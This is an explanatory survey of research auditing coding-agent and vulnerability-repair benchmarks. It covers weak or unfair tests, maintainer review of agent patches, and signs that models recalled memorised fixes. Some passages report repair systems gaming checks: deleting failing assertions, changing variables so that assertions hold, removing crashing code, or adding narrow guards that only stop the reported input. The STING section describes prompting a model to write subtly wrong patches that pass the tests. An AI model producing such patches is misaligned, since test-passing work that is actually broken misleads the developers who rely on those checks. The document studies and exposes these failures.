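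Many of the original SWE-bench tasks had unclear descriptions, unfair tests or unreliable set-ups. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks in 2024 to remove those with such flaws, which left the 500 in SWE-bench Verified.

GenProg guided its search with the same tests that decided whether a patch counted as a repair. SWE-bench doesn't show the agent the tests used to judge its patch, but the agent's model may have been trained on the fix.

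### Comparing agents' patches with the developers' fixes

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) studied all 877 plausible patches from three agents that were then state of the art: 311 from CodeStory, 301 from LearnByInteract and 265 from OpenHands.

The researchers first ran every test file in each repository, not just those the pull request had changed. Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) failed a test that the reference patch passes, excluding unreliable tests and tests of coding style. In one Django task, the agent had to make the program write session data in an older format. Its patch passed the benchmark's tests, but the program's existing function for reading that format could not read the result. A test for that function was in another file, which the benchmark never ran.

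To find faults that no existing test catches, Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff, which looks for a test that the agent's patch and the reference patch answer differently. It works in four steps:

1. It runs the repository's tests and records the chain of calls from each test to the patched code. The first function in the chain that isn't itself test code becomes a target, because developers who call a function directly in a test usually have firm expectations of it. PatchDiff keeps up to ten targets, preferring those closest to the patched code.
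2. For each target, it gives a language model (GPT-4o mini) both patches, the surrounding code and examples of the call chains. The model has to write a test file that passes under one patch and fails under the other, and it gets ten tries.
3. If a test fails under both patches, the model gets up to two rounds to correct it so that it passes under the reference patch.
4. PatchDiff discards tests that reach the patched code through some other function. It runs the rest 20 times under each patch, and keeps a test if it passes all 20 runs under one patch and fails at least once under the other.

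Wu and colleagues point out that the last rule is uneven because it requires consistent passes but only a single failure. A test that fails at random in 3% of runs, regardless of the patch, would get through this filter about half the time.

One of the patches that PatchDiff exposed was for SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. SymPy raises an error if a point has imaginary coordinates, but a user found that with automatic evaluation off, even (1, 2) raised the error. The check computed `im(a)`, the imaginary part of a coordinate, and raised the error if the result counted as true. With evaluation off, `im(1)` returns an unevaluated expression instead of 0, and Python counts that expression as true. The developers' reference patch changed the check to `im(a).is_zero is False`, which works in both modes. CodeStory's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. This allowed (1,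 2) and passed the benchmark's tests, but it also allowed points with imaginary coordinates. PatchDiff's test tries to create (*i*, 1) with evaluation off, which raises an error with the reference patch but not with CodeStory's.

PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). Wu and colleagues worked out how these overlap with the 68 patches that failed a developer's test:

| | PatchDiff found a difference | PatchDiff found none |
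|---|---|---|
| Failed one of the developers' tests | 45 | 23 |
| Passed all the developers' tests | 215 | 594 |

The 23 patches in the top right are known to be wrong, and PatchDiff missed them. They make up a third of the 68, so a patch that PatchDiff does not flag may well be wrong too.

A patch can differ from the reference without being wrong, so Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong, 4 correct and 51 uncertain. Eleven of the wrong patches, like the SymPy one, fixed the issue but broke something that used to work. Six fixed only some of the cases in the issue, three contained unnecessary changes that did harm, and two had plain coding errors in branches that no test reached. Two of the correct patches differed from the reference only because the developers had changed something unrelated to the issue. PatchDiff flagged the other two because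 they behaved differently on inputs that the program was never meant to accept.

The 51 uncertain patches differ from the developers' patches in behavior that the issues don't specify. In one issue, the plotting library Matplotlib crashed when a user saved a figure to a file, because the figure held a reference to its drawing window. CodeStory's patch drops the reference on saving and leaves it empty when the figure is loaded, which is common practice. The developers' patch keeps the window accessible after loading, though nobody had specified whether it should be.

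If the sample is typical, about 74 of the 260 flagged patches are wrong. The developers' tests alone caught another 23, which brings the total to 97, or 11% of the 877. If all the uncertain patches were wrong too, the figure would be about 31%. Neither estimate includes faults in the 594 patches that passed both checks.

Of the 77 hand-checked patches, 21 differed from the developers' fixes because the agent had done something extra, such as handling a special case that the developers had left alone. Only four differed because the agent had left out a change. Extra changes were responsible for eight of the 22 wrong patches, so they deserve a reviewer's attention.

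### Misread logs and stronger tests

SWE-bench's harness saves the tests' output to a log, and a program called a parser extracts each test's name and result from it. A mistake in the parser can change a verdict even if the tests ran properly. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a later benchmark, where the parser cut off each test's title at the first parenthesis and so could not tell apart two tests whose titles differed only after that point.

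*UTBoost* (2025) corrected SWE-bench's parser and used a language model to generate new tests. Wu and colleagues report that the parser corrections alone changed the verdicts on 64 patches in SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset, and 79 in SWE-bench Verified. These figures cannot be added together because the two subsets share tasks. Whenever an agent's patch and the reference patch gave different results on the new tests, two of the researchers read the tests and patches and decided whether the original tests had been inadequate.

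UTBoost's added tests found few faults in SWE-bench Verified. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with UTBoost, tried a more aggressive method on 11,041 plausible patches from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard at the end of 2025. UTBoost's tests rejected 105 of these patches.

In SWE-ABS, GPT-5 first writes tests from the issue, the reference patch and the pull request's tests. It then looks for tests that depend on incidental details of the reference patch, such as the exact wording of an error message, and loosens them. Next, SWE-ABS finds the lines in the same function or class that affect the patched lines or depend on them, and GPT-5 writes tests for any of these lines that no test executes.

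In the final stage, mutation, GPT-5 writes faulty versions of the reference patch that still pass the original tests, and a majority vote of three language-model judgments determines whether each version behaves differently from the reference. If a faulty version passes the new tests, GPT-5 writes another test to catch it. If a version behaves the same as the reference but fails, GPT-5 loosens the test responsible. The first tests that GPT-5 wrote caught at least one previously accepted patch on 190 of the 500 tasks. Covering the unexecuted lines raised the number of tasks to 198, and mutation raised it to 251. Executing more lines helped less than checking their results, as in the Java projects where tests ran code without checking it.

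The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches (19.8%). The agent TRAE, using the model Doubao-Seed-Code, fell from first place to fifth as its score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%. One task was to make Django's PostgreSQL client pass the database password to another program through an environment variable. Environment variables must be text, so the reference patch converts the password to text first. The original test tried only a text password, so it passed 25 patches that lack the conversion and fail when the password is set as a number.

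Yu, Cao and colleagues describe all 2,184 rejected patches as semantically incorrect, which is more than their evidence shows. They inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found 53 tasks whose tests required behaviour specific to the reference patch. They revised or removed these tests before counting. Without those 53 tasks, the number of rejected patches falls to 1,683, or 15% of the total. The revised tests still reject at least one patch on 45 of the 53 tasks (85%), compared with 206 of the other 447 (46%). Some of the revised tests may still be too strict, or these tasks may be easier to get wrong.

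The preprint reports a false-negative rate of 10.6% (53 out of 500). Wu and colleagues note that this is the share of tasks with a bad new test, not the share of valid patches that the tests reject. A check of the rejected patches could have measured the second share, but Yu, Cao and colleagues examined 100 of them only to sort them by type of error. In the preprint, 47 have faulty logic, 35 are incomplete fixes, 7 mix up data types, 6 mishandle boundary values, 1 is off by one and 4 have other errors. Their slides from the 2026 ICML conference list 46 logic errors, 29 incomplete fixes, 13 type errors and 12 boundary errors. Neither version has a category for correct or uncertain patches, though Wang and colleagues had classed two-thirds of their sample as uncertain.

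In *SWE-Proof* (2026), new tests overturned 26.8% of the patches that had passed every test in SWE-bench Verified. A patch counted as overturned if it failed a new test that the reference patch passed, so some of these patches may be valid alternatives.

### Altered versions of the reference patch

The results of the audits so far depend on which agents' patches the researchers collected. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmark Tests Strong Enough?*, used altered versions of the benchmark's reference patches instead. Their tool, STING, makes small changes to each reference patch and counts how many altered versions still pass the original tests. At least one altered version passed on 385 of the 500 tasks (77%).

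STING's 32 mechanical rules, such as swapping `==` for `!=` or making a condition always false, produced a passing variant on only 50 tasks. GPT-5 mini, which read the tests and was told to write a slightly wrong patch that would probably pass them, produced one on 380. STING filtered out variants that a language model judged equivalent to the reference, but that judge can be mistaken. The 77% measures how often a deliberate attempt to get a wrong patch past the tests can succeed, not how often agents write such patches.

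Two of the researchers studied the surviving variants for 77 of these tasks to see why the tests missed them. In 43 tasks the tests used too few inputs. In 15 they did not run one of the paths that the patch had changed, in 13 their assertions were too weak, and in 6 they ran in a cleaner environment than real users have. One test with a weak assertion checked a Django class that splits results into pages. The fix was supposed to make a loop over this class produce page objects, but the test turned each page into a plain list before comparing the contents, so variants that returned plain lists passed.

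STING then uses each surviving variant to generate new tests. A new test must pass on the reference patch and fail on at least one variant. It must also pass on rewritten copies of the reference patch, such as copies with new variable names or reordered comparisons. This last requirement removes tests that depend on how the code is written, but not tests that depend on an incidental output of the reference patch, because the rewritten copies produce that output too. STING relies on a language model to judge those tests.

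STING produced 1,014 new tests for 211 tasks, which lowered the resolved rates of the top ten agents by 4.2% to 9.0%. One test exposed an error in a patch by the agent Trae for `escape()`, a Django function that converts special characters for display on web pages. The issue required a change to the output format. Another function, `urlize()`, has to reverse that conversion before it can recognise web addresses, so the developers updated both. Trae's patch updated only `escape()`, which was the only one of the two that the original tests checked. STING's test sends text through both functions and checks the resulting address.

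Li and colleagues also cite Wang and colleagues' 29.6% as the share of incorrect patches. But 29.6% is the share of patches for which PatchDiff found a difference, and Wang and colleagues could not classify most of those patches as right or wrong.

### What maintainers would merge

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study that used human reviewers instead of more tests. It hired four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 patches by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, without knowing who or what had written each one.

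The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, all of which the projects had merged years before. METR therefore scaled the models' results to that baseline, so that a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower than on the benchmark, and the maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests.

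The figure of one half is a rejection rate, and some of the rejected patches may be correct. Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch did not correctly do what the issue required, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for instance because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The first two reasons describe overfitting patches. Maintainers have good reason to refuse a patch for poor quality alone, even if it is correct.

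The reasons patches fell short varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed at the basic job. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would earlier have failed the tests had only quality problems, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved on quality. GPT-5 did substantially worse on quality than the Claude models.

METR also applied a more lenient standard, which a patch met if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human patches met it. The models' scores were still roughly half their benchmark scores, which suggests many rejected patches needed more than minor cleanup.

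The reviews differed from normal practice in ways that could affect the results. Maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. Each model had one attempt, while human contributors normally revise a patch after comments. METR thinks that better prompting might resolve many of the quality problems, and does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches.

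### Tests that reject valid fixes

A benchmark can also fail an agent that did the job properly. OpenAI looked for such cases among 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. They found serious faults in the tests, the description or both for 59.4% of the 138, which comes to 82 tasks:

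- In 49 tasks (35.5%), the tests insist on a particular implementation and reject other working solutions. OpenAI calls these tests narrow.
- In 26 tasks (18.8%), the tests check for features that the description never mentions. OpenAI calls these tests wide.
- The other seven tasks (5.1%) have assorted faults.

One of the narrow tests belongs to Pylint, a program that checks Python code. The issue was that Pylint's diagram tool ignored type annotations. The developers' fix added a helper function named `get_annotation`, which the issue doesn't mention, and the test file imports that function by name. An agent that fixes the diagrams without creating a function of that name fails before any test runs.

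The other fault appears in a SymPy task whose pull request resolved three issues with a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The benchmark used only the third issue as the task description, but the tests cover all three. Agents in OpenAI's runs often fixed the described issue and failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks and found 82 of them (59.4%) faulty. That rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a model kept failing. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark, and OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. If no agent could solve any of the 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

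Some models nevertheless solved tasks that should have been almost impossible, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not clearly specify. The model's written reasoning referred to Django having added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce some of the developers' fixes from memory. An unfair test therefore favours a model that has seen the answer over one that solves the problem in its own way. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026.

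In METR's study, maintainers looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. This need not contradict the earlier result, because METR did not select issues that a strong model had repeatedly failed to solve. Its maintainers were also deciding whether to merge a patch, so they could turn down a working patch for its style. Both results are compatible with a benchmark whose tests are mostly fair but whose unfair tests account for a large share of the failures that remain as models improve.

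A claim that a test is too strict needs evidence, as does a claim that a patch is wrong. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), an audit of a related collection of tasks called SWE-Gym, checked such claims by experiment. Whenever a language model flagged a test as possibly too strict, a coding agent wrote a fix that followed the task description but differed from the reference patch in the disputed detail. If the test rejected this fix, the rejection was concrete evidence for the claim, although language models still had to judge whether the alternative fix was reasonable.

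### SWE-Bench Pro and the benchmarks of late 2026

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. The tasks are larger, and each lists requirements and interfaces so that agents don't have to guess the names that the tests rely on.

SWE-Bench Pro had both kinds of fault. Yu, Cao and colleagues tried SWE-ABS on 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that at least one agent had solved, and the strengthened tests rejected a previously accepted patch on 97 of them. That is a higher proportion than on SWE-bench Verified, even though SWE-Bench Pro was much harder for agents, so difficult tasks can also have weak tests.

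In at least one task, a test expects the wrong result. The task comes from Flipt, a program for switching software features on and off, which has an "is not one of" operator. Flipt's developers at first mistakenly made this operator behave like "is one of", and their tests expected that behavior. One test checks whether 3 is not one of 5, 3.14159 and 4, and expects false, although the correct answer is true. The developers later corrected the operator, but the benchmark uses the tests from the earlier change, so an agent has to reproduce the bug to pass.

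OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. An automated review with a final human check flagged 200 of the 731 tasks as broken, and a separate group of engineers flagged 249. The faults included tests that were too strict, missing requirements, misleading descriptions and tests so weak that incomplete fixes could pass.

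In October 2026 Dan and colleagues released SWE-Bench Pro V2, with 642 tasks. They had repaired 391 of the original tasks and discarded 89. The main fault was in the harness or the environment for 247 of these 480 tasks, and for 141 the tests required something the instructions left out. In one task, the instructions said to use an application's folder name, and two agents reported `Sample.app`. The test required `Sample`, because the reference patch removed `.app`.

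To check a rewritten instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch wrote a solution from the text alone. Dan and colleagues kept the rewrite only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This check is good evidence that the instructions contain what an agent needs, but it does little to show that the tests catch wrong patches. The engineers generally did not write new tests, though they discarded 33 tasks with weak tests and repaired one. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) then found that a wrong patch could still pass on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the new version.

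Claude Opus 5 resolves 99.4% of SWE-Bench Pro V2, so the full set can no longer separate the leading models. No single benchmark has replaced SWE-bench Verified. Some newer ones go beyond tests, as METR did. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), maintainers of open-source projects write the criteria for an acceptable change, and a solution that fails an essential criterion scores zero. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has an interest in how people measure such products.

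Wang and colleagues, the SWE-ABS team and METR audited patches from 2025 or earlier, written by models as recent as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The error rates they found may not hold for the models of late 2026. The faults in the benchmark's tests still affect anyone who uses it, whichever model wrote the patch.

### What a claim of correctness should record

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail. The trail would include the results of audits, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked solutions and a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks. Wu and colleagues propose a record for each individual verdict, with five parts. The claim that CodeStory solved the SymPy issue about imaginary coordinates shows what each part would contain:

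- **Where the tests came from, and who saw them.** The deciding tests came from the developers' pull request, and the agent could not see them as it worked. The record should also state whether the agent got any pass or fail results, and whether its model could have met the fix in training.
- **Which behaviour the tests cover.** They cover ordinary coordinates with automatic evaluation off. They do not try imaginary coordinates in that mode, so the claim should not extend to them.
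- **What decides the right answer.** For the benchmark's verdict, it was the developers' assertions. For PatchDiff's verdict, it was the reference patch. If a model wrote both the patch and a test, the record should mention that too, because both may rest on the same misreading.
- **What actually ran.** Besides each test's outcome, this covers the versions of the program and its dependencies and the list of test files that the harness selected. Without that list, nobody can tell that the harness left out most of the repository's test files.
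- **How people settled the final verdict.** PatchDiff showed only that the two patches differ. Wang and colleagues called CodeStory's patch wrong because SymPy had previously refused imaginary coordinates and the issue gave no reason to stop. The record should contain that reason, the test that exposes the difference and any disagreement among the reviewers. Where they cannot decide, as with the Matplotlib figure, it should say "uncertain".

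Wu and colleagues do not combine the five parts into a score, because strong evidence on one part does not make up for a weakness in another. They have not yet tested whether keeping such records leads to better decisions about patches.

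## Security patches that stop the crash and break the function

A system that repairs security bugs usually starts from an input that crashes the program, called a proof of concept, rather than from a written issue, as the agents on SWE-bench do. Most of the bugs in this section are memory errors in C or C++ programs, such as reading past the end of an array, and attackers can sometimes use them to steal data or run code. To detect these errors, developers compile the program with a sanitizer. It adds checks that stop the program at an invalid memory access and print the crash stack, the chain of function calls that led there.

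A patch usually counts as acceptable if the proof of concept no longer crashes the program and the existing tests pass. *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed earlier repair systems and found that most of the leading ones use both checks, while several check only the crash. For 35 C and C++ vulnerabilities in *ExploreRepair* (2026), the crashing input was the only test, because their benchmark has no unit tests.

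Checking only whether the program still crashes is convenient because nobody has to work out the correct output. But a patch passes this check as long as the program doesn't crash, whether it returns an error message, an empty result or a wrong number. The existing tests rarely cover the crashing input, because a test that used it would have failed before the repair, and a suite that was passing then doesn't contain one.

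### The range() bug in PHP

PHP's `range()` function builds a list of values between two limits, which can be numbers or text. For example, `range(1, 3)` gives 1, 2 and 3. A user reported that `range(9.9, '0')` crashed the PHP interpreter.

PHP has a numeric code for each type of value: 4 for an integer, 5 for a floating-point number such as 9.9, and 6 for a string. Inside `range()`, the one-digit string `'0'` gets the code 7. That is normally the code for an array, but according to PHP's *Backward Incompatible Changes*, `range()` has refused arrays since version 8.3, so here it must be an internal marker. The faulty code, simplified, was:

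```c
if (start_type >= IS_STRING || end_type >= IS_STRING) {
    if (start_type + end_type < 2 * IS_STRING)
        goto handle_numeric_inputs;
    low  = first_character(start);
    high = first_character(end);
    /* build a list of characters */
}
```

The outer condition checks whether at least one limit is text. If the other limit is a number, the inner condition should then send the call to the numeric branch. It adds the two limits' codes and checks whether the sum is below 2 × 6 = 12. A float and an ordinary string give 5 + 6 = 11, and an integer and `'0'` give 4 + 7 = 11, so both calls correctly go to the numeric branch. But 9.9 and `'0'` give 5 + 7 = 12, the same sum as two ordinary strings. PHP therefore tries to read the first character of 9.9, treats part of the number as a memory address, and crashes.

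The developers replaced the sum with a separate test of each code:

```c
if (start_type < IS_STRING || end_type < IS_STRING)
```

Since 5 is less than 6, the call now goes to the numeric branch. A repair system's patch instead left the faulty sum in place and added a check, just before PHP reads the characters, that raises an error if either limit is not a string.

Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's roughly 18,700 existing tests. The developers also wrote a new test for the bug, in which `range(9.9, '0')` should return ten numbers, from 9.9 down to 0.9 in steps of 1. With the machine's patch, the same call ends in a fatal error, with a message that the first argument must be a valid string. PHP's documentation allows a mixture of numbers and numeric text, so the machine's patch makes PHP reject a valid call. The developers' fix went out in PHP 8.3.3, according to release notes that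 Linux Compatible reproduced.

### Testing 2,952 accepted patches again

To measure how often this happens, Yu, Shi and colleagues built PVBench from 209 vulnerabilities in 20 open-source C and C++ projects, including PHP, the Python interpreter and Google's JavaScript engine V8. The maintainers had written a new test with each fix. The researchers left out fixes that also added features, because a repair system could not have guessed what those features were.

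The maintainers' tests start from the crashing input and add a statement of what should happen instead. They do this in three ways:

- **Checking the output.** The test runs the program on the crashing input and compares what it prints with a stored result, as PHP's test for `range()` does. The projects that work this way account for 110 of the bugs.
- **Checking intermediate results.** A library has no output of its own, so the test calls its functions in order and checks what each returns. In a test for HDF5, a library for scientific data, the call that used to crash must return a failure code. Projects with tests of this kind account for 27 bugs.
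- **Letting a script check itself.** For interpreters, the crashing input is itself a program, and the developers add assertions to it. One Python test calls `sys.remote_exec(0, None)` and requires a `TypeError`, Python's standard complaint about an argument of the wrong type. Projects with such tests account for the other 72 bugs.

The researchers ran three repair systems, PatchAgent, San2Patch and SWE-Agent, with two language models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each of the six combinations made 1,045 attempts, five per bug. The researchers checked the patches with the usual procedure, then ran the maintainers' new tests on those that passed.

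| System | Model | Accepted by the usual procedure | Of these, failed the new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 873 | 350 (40%) |
| PatchAgent | GPT-4.1 | 798 | 333 (42%) |
| San2Patch | Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 215 (50%) |
| San2Patch | GPT-4.1 | 396 | 191 (48%) |
| SWE-Agent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 303 | 98 (32%) |
| SWE-Agent | GPT-4.1 | 150 | 63 (42%) |
| All | | 2,952 | 1,250 (42.3%) |

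The researchers then compared the 1,702 patches that passed the new tests with the maintainers' fixes by hand. They judged 1,266 equivalent to the fix, 56 correct but slower, and 208 correct but harder to understand or maintain. The remaining 172 only bypassed a check. Some of these allocated far more memory than the program needed, so that a faulty index would still land inside the buffer. Others deleted a failing assertion, or changed a variable on the line before so that the assertion would hold. With the 1,250 failures, this makes 1,422 wrong patches, or 48% of those the usual procedure had accepted.

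The 48% figure counts every patch that failed a new test as wrong, which is probably a little too strict. Developers often make these tests by running the fixed program and recording what it prints. One test for the XML library libxml2, for instance, compares the full text of an error message, so a correct patch with different wording would fail it. Yu, Shi and colleagues sorted all 1,250 failures by cause but had no category for valid alternatives. The range() patch is clearly wrong, because it returns an error where the caller should get ten numbers.

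Running a system again often doesn't help. Every accepted patch from all six combinations failed the new tests for 59 of the 209 bugs and passed them for another 65. The researchers conclude that success depends mostly on the bug and less on the choice of system. A developer who takes agreement between several patches as a sign of correctness would be misled on those 59 bugs.

### Fixing the place where the program crashes

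A crash report shows where the program failed, but the mistake that caused the failure may be somewhere else. Yu, Shi and colleagues found three causes for the 1,250 failures.

The most common problem, found in 680 patches (54%), was violating the program's specification. These patches, including the range() patch, change the right function but make it behave in a way its documentation rules out.

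Another 515 patches (41%) misidentified the root cause. One bug was in the part of Python that represents programs as trees. Each type of tree node must have a list called `_fields` that names its parts. If a script deleted this list and then created a node, Python crashed when it tried to search the missing list. The developers changed the code that creates nodes to raise an error if the list is missing. The repair system instead added a check for missing lists to the general search function where the crash occurred. Python no longer crashed, but it could still start to build a node whose type lacked the required list. The researchers put a patch in this category if it changed a different function from the developers' fix. This is only a rough test of whether the repair system misunderstood the bug, but all of these patches had also failed the maintainers' tests.

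The last 55 patches (4%) changed the right location and respected the specification but used poor coding practice. One was for the compiler framework LLVM, where adding a size to an offset could exceed the largest number that fits in 64 bits. The patch did the addition and then checked whether the result was larger than the offset. In C++, overflow in ordinary signed arithmetic is undefined behaviour, so the result is not defined and a compiler may assume that overflow never happens. The compiler can therefore delete the check. The developers' fix instead used a function from LLVM's own library that reports overflow safely.

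Several of these patches stop the crash without fixing its cause. The range() patch also does this, since it changes the right function but leaves the faulty sum in place. Yu, Shi and colleagues suspect that some kinds of bug make such patches more likely. The standard fix for missing values and certain buffer overflows is a check just before the access, and patches for these bugs often failed the new tests.

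### PatchBench and agents from 2026

PVBench tested two models from 2025. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, and looked at symptom fixes directly. The agent Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the tasks on SEC-bench, an older benchmark of 300 C and C++ vulnerabilities, but SEC-bench tested each patch on only a single crashing input. For 92 of the tasks, the developers had fixed a function that was not on the crash stack. In 64% of these, the agent's patch changed a function on the crash stack and still passed.

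One such patch was for mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby language. Its compiler translates a script into simple instructions, and a virtual machine carries them out. If a call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler should pack them into an array. In one kind of call, two extra arguments bring 13 ordinary ones up to 15, but the compiler compared only the 13 with its limit of 14, so it did not pack them. The virtual machine counted all 15 and treated the first argument as an array. The developers corrected the compiler's limit. The agent instead added a check to one function in the virtual machine that the first argument was an array.

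The agent's patch stops the reported crash, but other functions read their arguments the same way and can still crash. The patch also fails when the first argument is an array. The array passes the check, and mruby unpacks it as though it were the whole list of arguments. The script then continues with the wrong values and gives no warning.

PatchBench has 213 tasks from 32 projects, and in every task the correct fix belongs in code that is not on the crash stack. To test a patch, Shen and colleagues generate more inputs by fuzzing the vulnerable program. One fuzzer starts from the proof of concept and looks for close variants, while a second explores more widely. The researchers run every input on the vulnerable program and on a version with a corrected reference patch, then keep two groups. Crashing inputs trigger the bug only in the vulnerable version, and the first fuzzer alone found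 a median of 33 new ones per task. Benign inputs cause no memory error in either version.

A patch passes the security check if none of the crashing inputs still causes a memory error. To count as a solution, it must also cause no new errors on the benign inputs, produce the same results on them as the reference, and pass the project's unit tests. The table shows results for five of the 11 agents and the average for all 11. Atlantis won a vulnerability-repair competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, and the others are general coding agents.

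| Agent and model | Stops the original crash | Passes the security check | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| Average of all 11 | 83.1% | 65.9% | 45.3% |

On average, the crash-only test inflates the success rate by a factor of 1.83 (83.1 / 45.3). It also ranks the agents badly, since OpenHands with GPT-5 stops far more crashes than OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash but solves slightly fewer tasks. When Shen and colleagues raised the spending limit for each task from $5 to $25, Codex's score rose only from 59.2% to 61.5%.

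The factor of 1.83 applies to bugs that Shen and colleagues chose because a fix near the crash is likely to be wrong. Such bugs made up a little under a third of SEC-bench, so crash-only testing probably inflates results less on an ordinary mix of bugs. But some wrong patches pass even PatchBench's tests. When the researchers reviewed Codex's accepted patches by hand, 7.1% had left part of the root cause in place.

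On 81 tasks, Codex stopped the original crash but failed a later check. In 41 of them, it had added a local guard that blocked the reported input but let related inputs through. Other patches passed the security check but changed the program's results. In Assimp, a library that reads 3D models, a loop that skipped some of a model's faces didn't keep count properly and wrote past the end of a buffer. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter, which stopped the overflow but gave models the wrong number of faces.

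Some agents also removed the code that crashed, as GenProg and Kali had done. Buttercup, another system from the DARPA competition, patched the network analysis library nDPI by deleting the whole block that extracts information about encrypted connections. A smaller group of patches added a check that blocked many valid inputs along with the crashing one.

PatchBench differs most clearly from the usual procedure in comparing results on benign inputs. Without this check, the average agent would have scored 8.1 percentage points higher. Because an exact comparison could reject valid fixes, Shen and colleagues reviewed the 18 Codex patches that had failed only this check and judged all of them to be wrong.

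### Agents that may have remembered the fix

The 97.3% score on SEC-bench has another possible explanation. Its bugs and their fixes are public, so the models may have met them in training, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified. To look for signs of this, Shen and colleagues measured how closely each patch resembled the developers' fix:

similarity = 0.3*B* + 0.3*W* + 0.2*S* + 0.2*D*

*B* is the overlap between the changed lines of the two patches, and *W* is the same overlap with extra weight on the language's keywords. *S* and *D* compare the structure and data flow of the code around the change. The measure ignores comments and the wording of messages. A patch with a similarity above 0.75 counted as probably memorised. Three researchers hand-labelled pairs of patches to set this threshold, which produced no false alarms on a second sample.

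When a model saw only the vulnerable code and its immediate surroundings, 11% of its patches were above the threshold on average. When the same model worked as an agent with the whole repository, the figure was 25%. Shen and colleagues suggest that the extra context helps the model recall the fix. It could also help the agent work out the fix, and there may be only a few natural ways to write a missing bounds check. The researchers acknowledge that without the training data they cannot show that a particular patch was memorised.

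PatchBench makes recalling the original fix less useful. Shen and colleagues moved each old bug into a newer version of its project and rewrote the code around it, for example by renaming variables and reordering blocks, so that the original fix no longer applied. For the three agents they checked, 0% to 1.4% of patches then exceeded the similarity threshold. Part of this drop may come from the choice of tasks. About 40% of the patches had a similarity of zero because they changed a different part of the code from the reference patch, the mistake these tasks tend to provoke.

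### PatchEval-Verified and tests tied to one fix

Security bugs in C and C++ show up as crashes unusually often. *PatchEval* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collects vulnerabilities in Python, JavaScript and Go, where common problems include faulty login checks and web pages that run an attacker's script. A test for such a bug has to attempt the attack and check whether it worked. The researchers built runnable environments for 230 of the bugs. The best system they tried, in late 2025, repaired 53 of them (23.0%).

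In July 2026 ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, released PatchEval-Verified, a revised version of the same 230 cases. Its documentation, *A New Benchmark for Evaluating LLMs / Agents on Patching Real-World Vulnerabilities* (2026), explains that some of the original security tests came from the projects' own regression tests and depended so closely on how the developers had written their fix that they rejected other valid repairs. OpenAI had found the same fault in SWE-bench Verified. The new tests check whether the vulnerability can still be exploited.

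Codex now repairs 193 of the 230 cases (83.9%) with GPT-5.6 Sol, 187 with GPT-5.5 and 185 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The rise from 23.0% reflects better models, better agents and different tests, and nobody has published how much each contributed. The new scores also don't show how many patches left the rest of the program working. *ExploreRepair* found that only 176 of the 230 original cases had both an exploit test and a unit-test suite, and the improvements ByteDance lists are to the exploit tests.

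Rewriting a test can weaken it by accident. *SIExBench* (2026), a benchmark of bugs that leak sensitive information, uses developers' tests that were rewritten to remove demands specific to one fix. Two of the researchers independently compared each rewritten test with the issue report, the developers' patch and the original test to check that nothing else had been removed.

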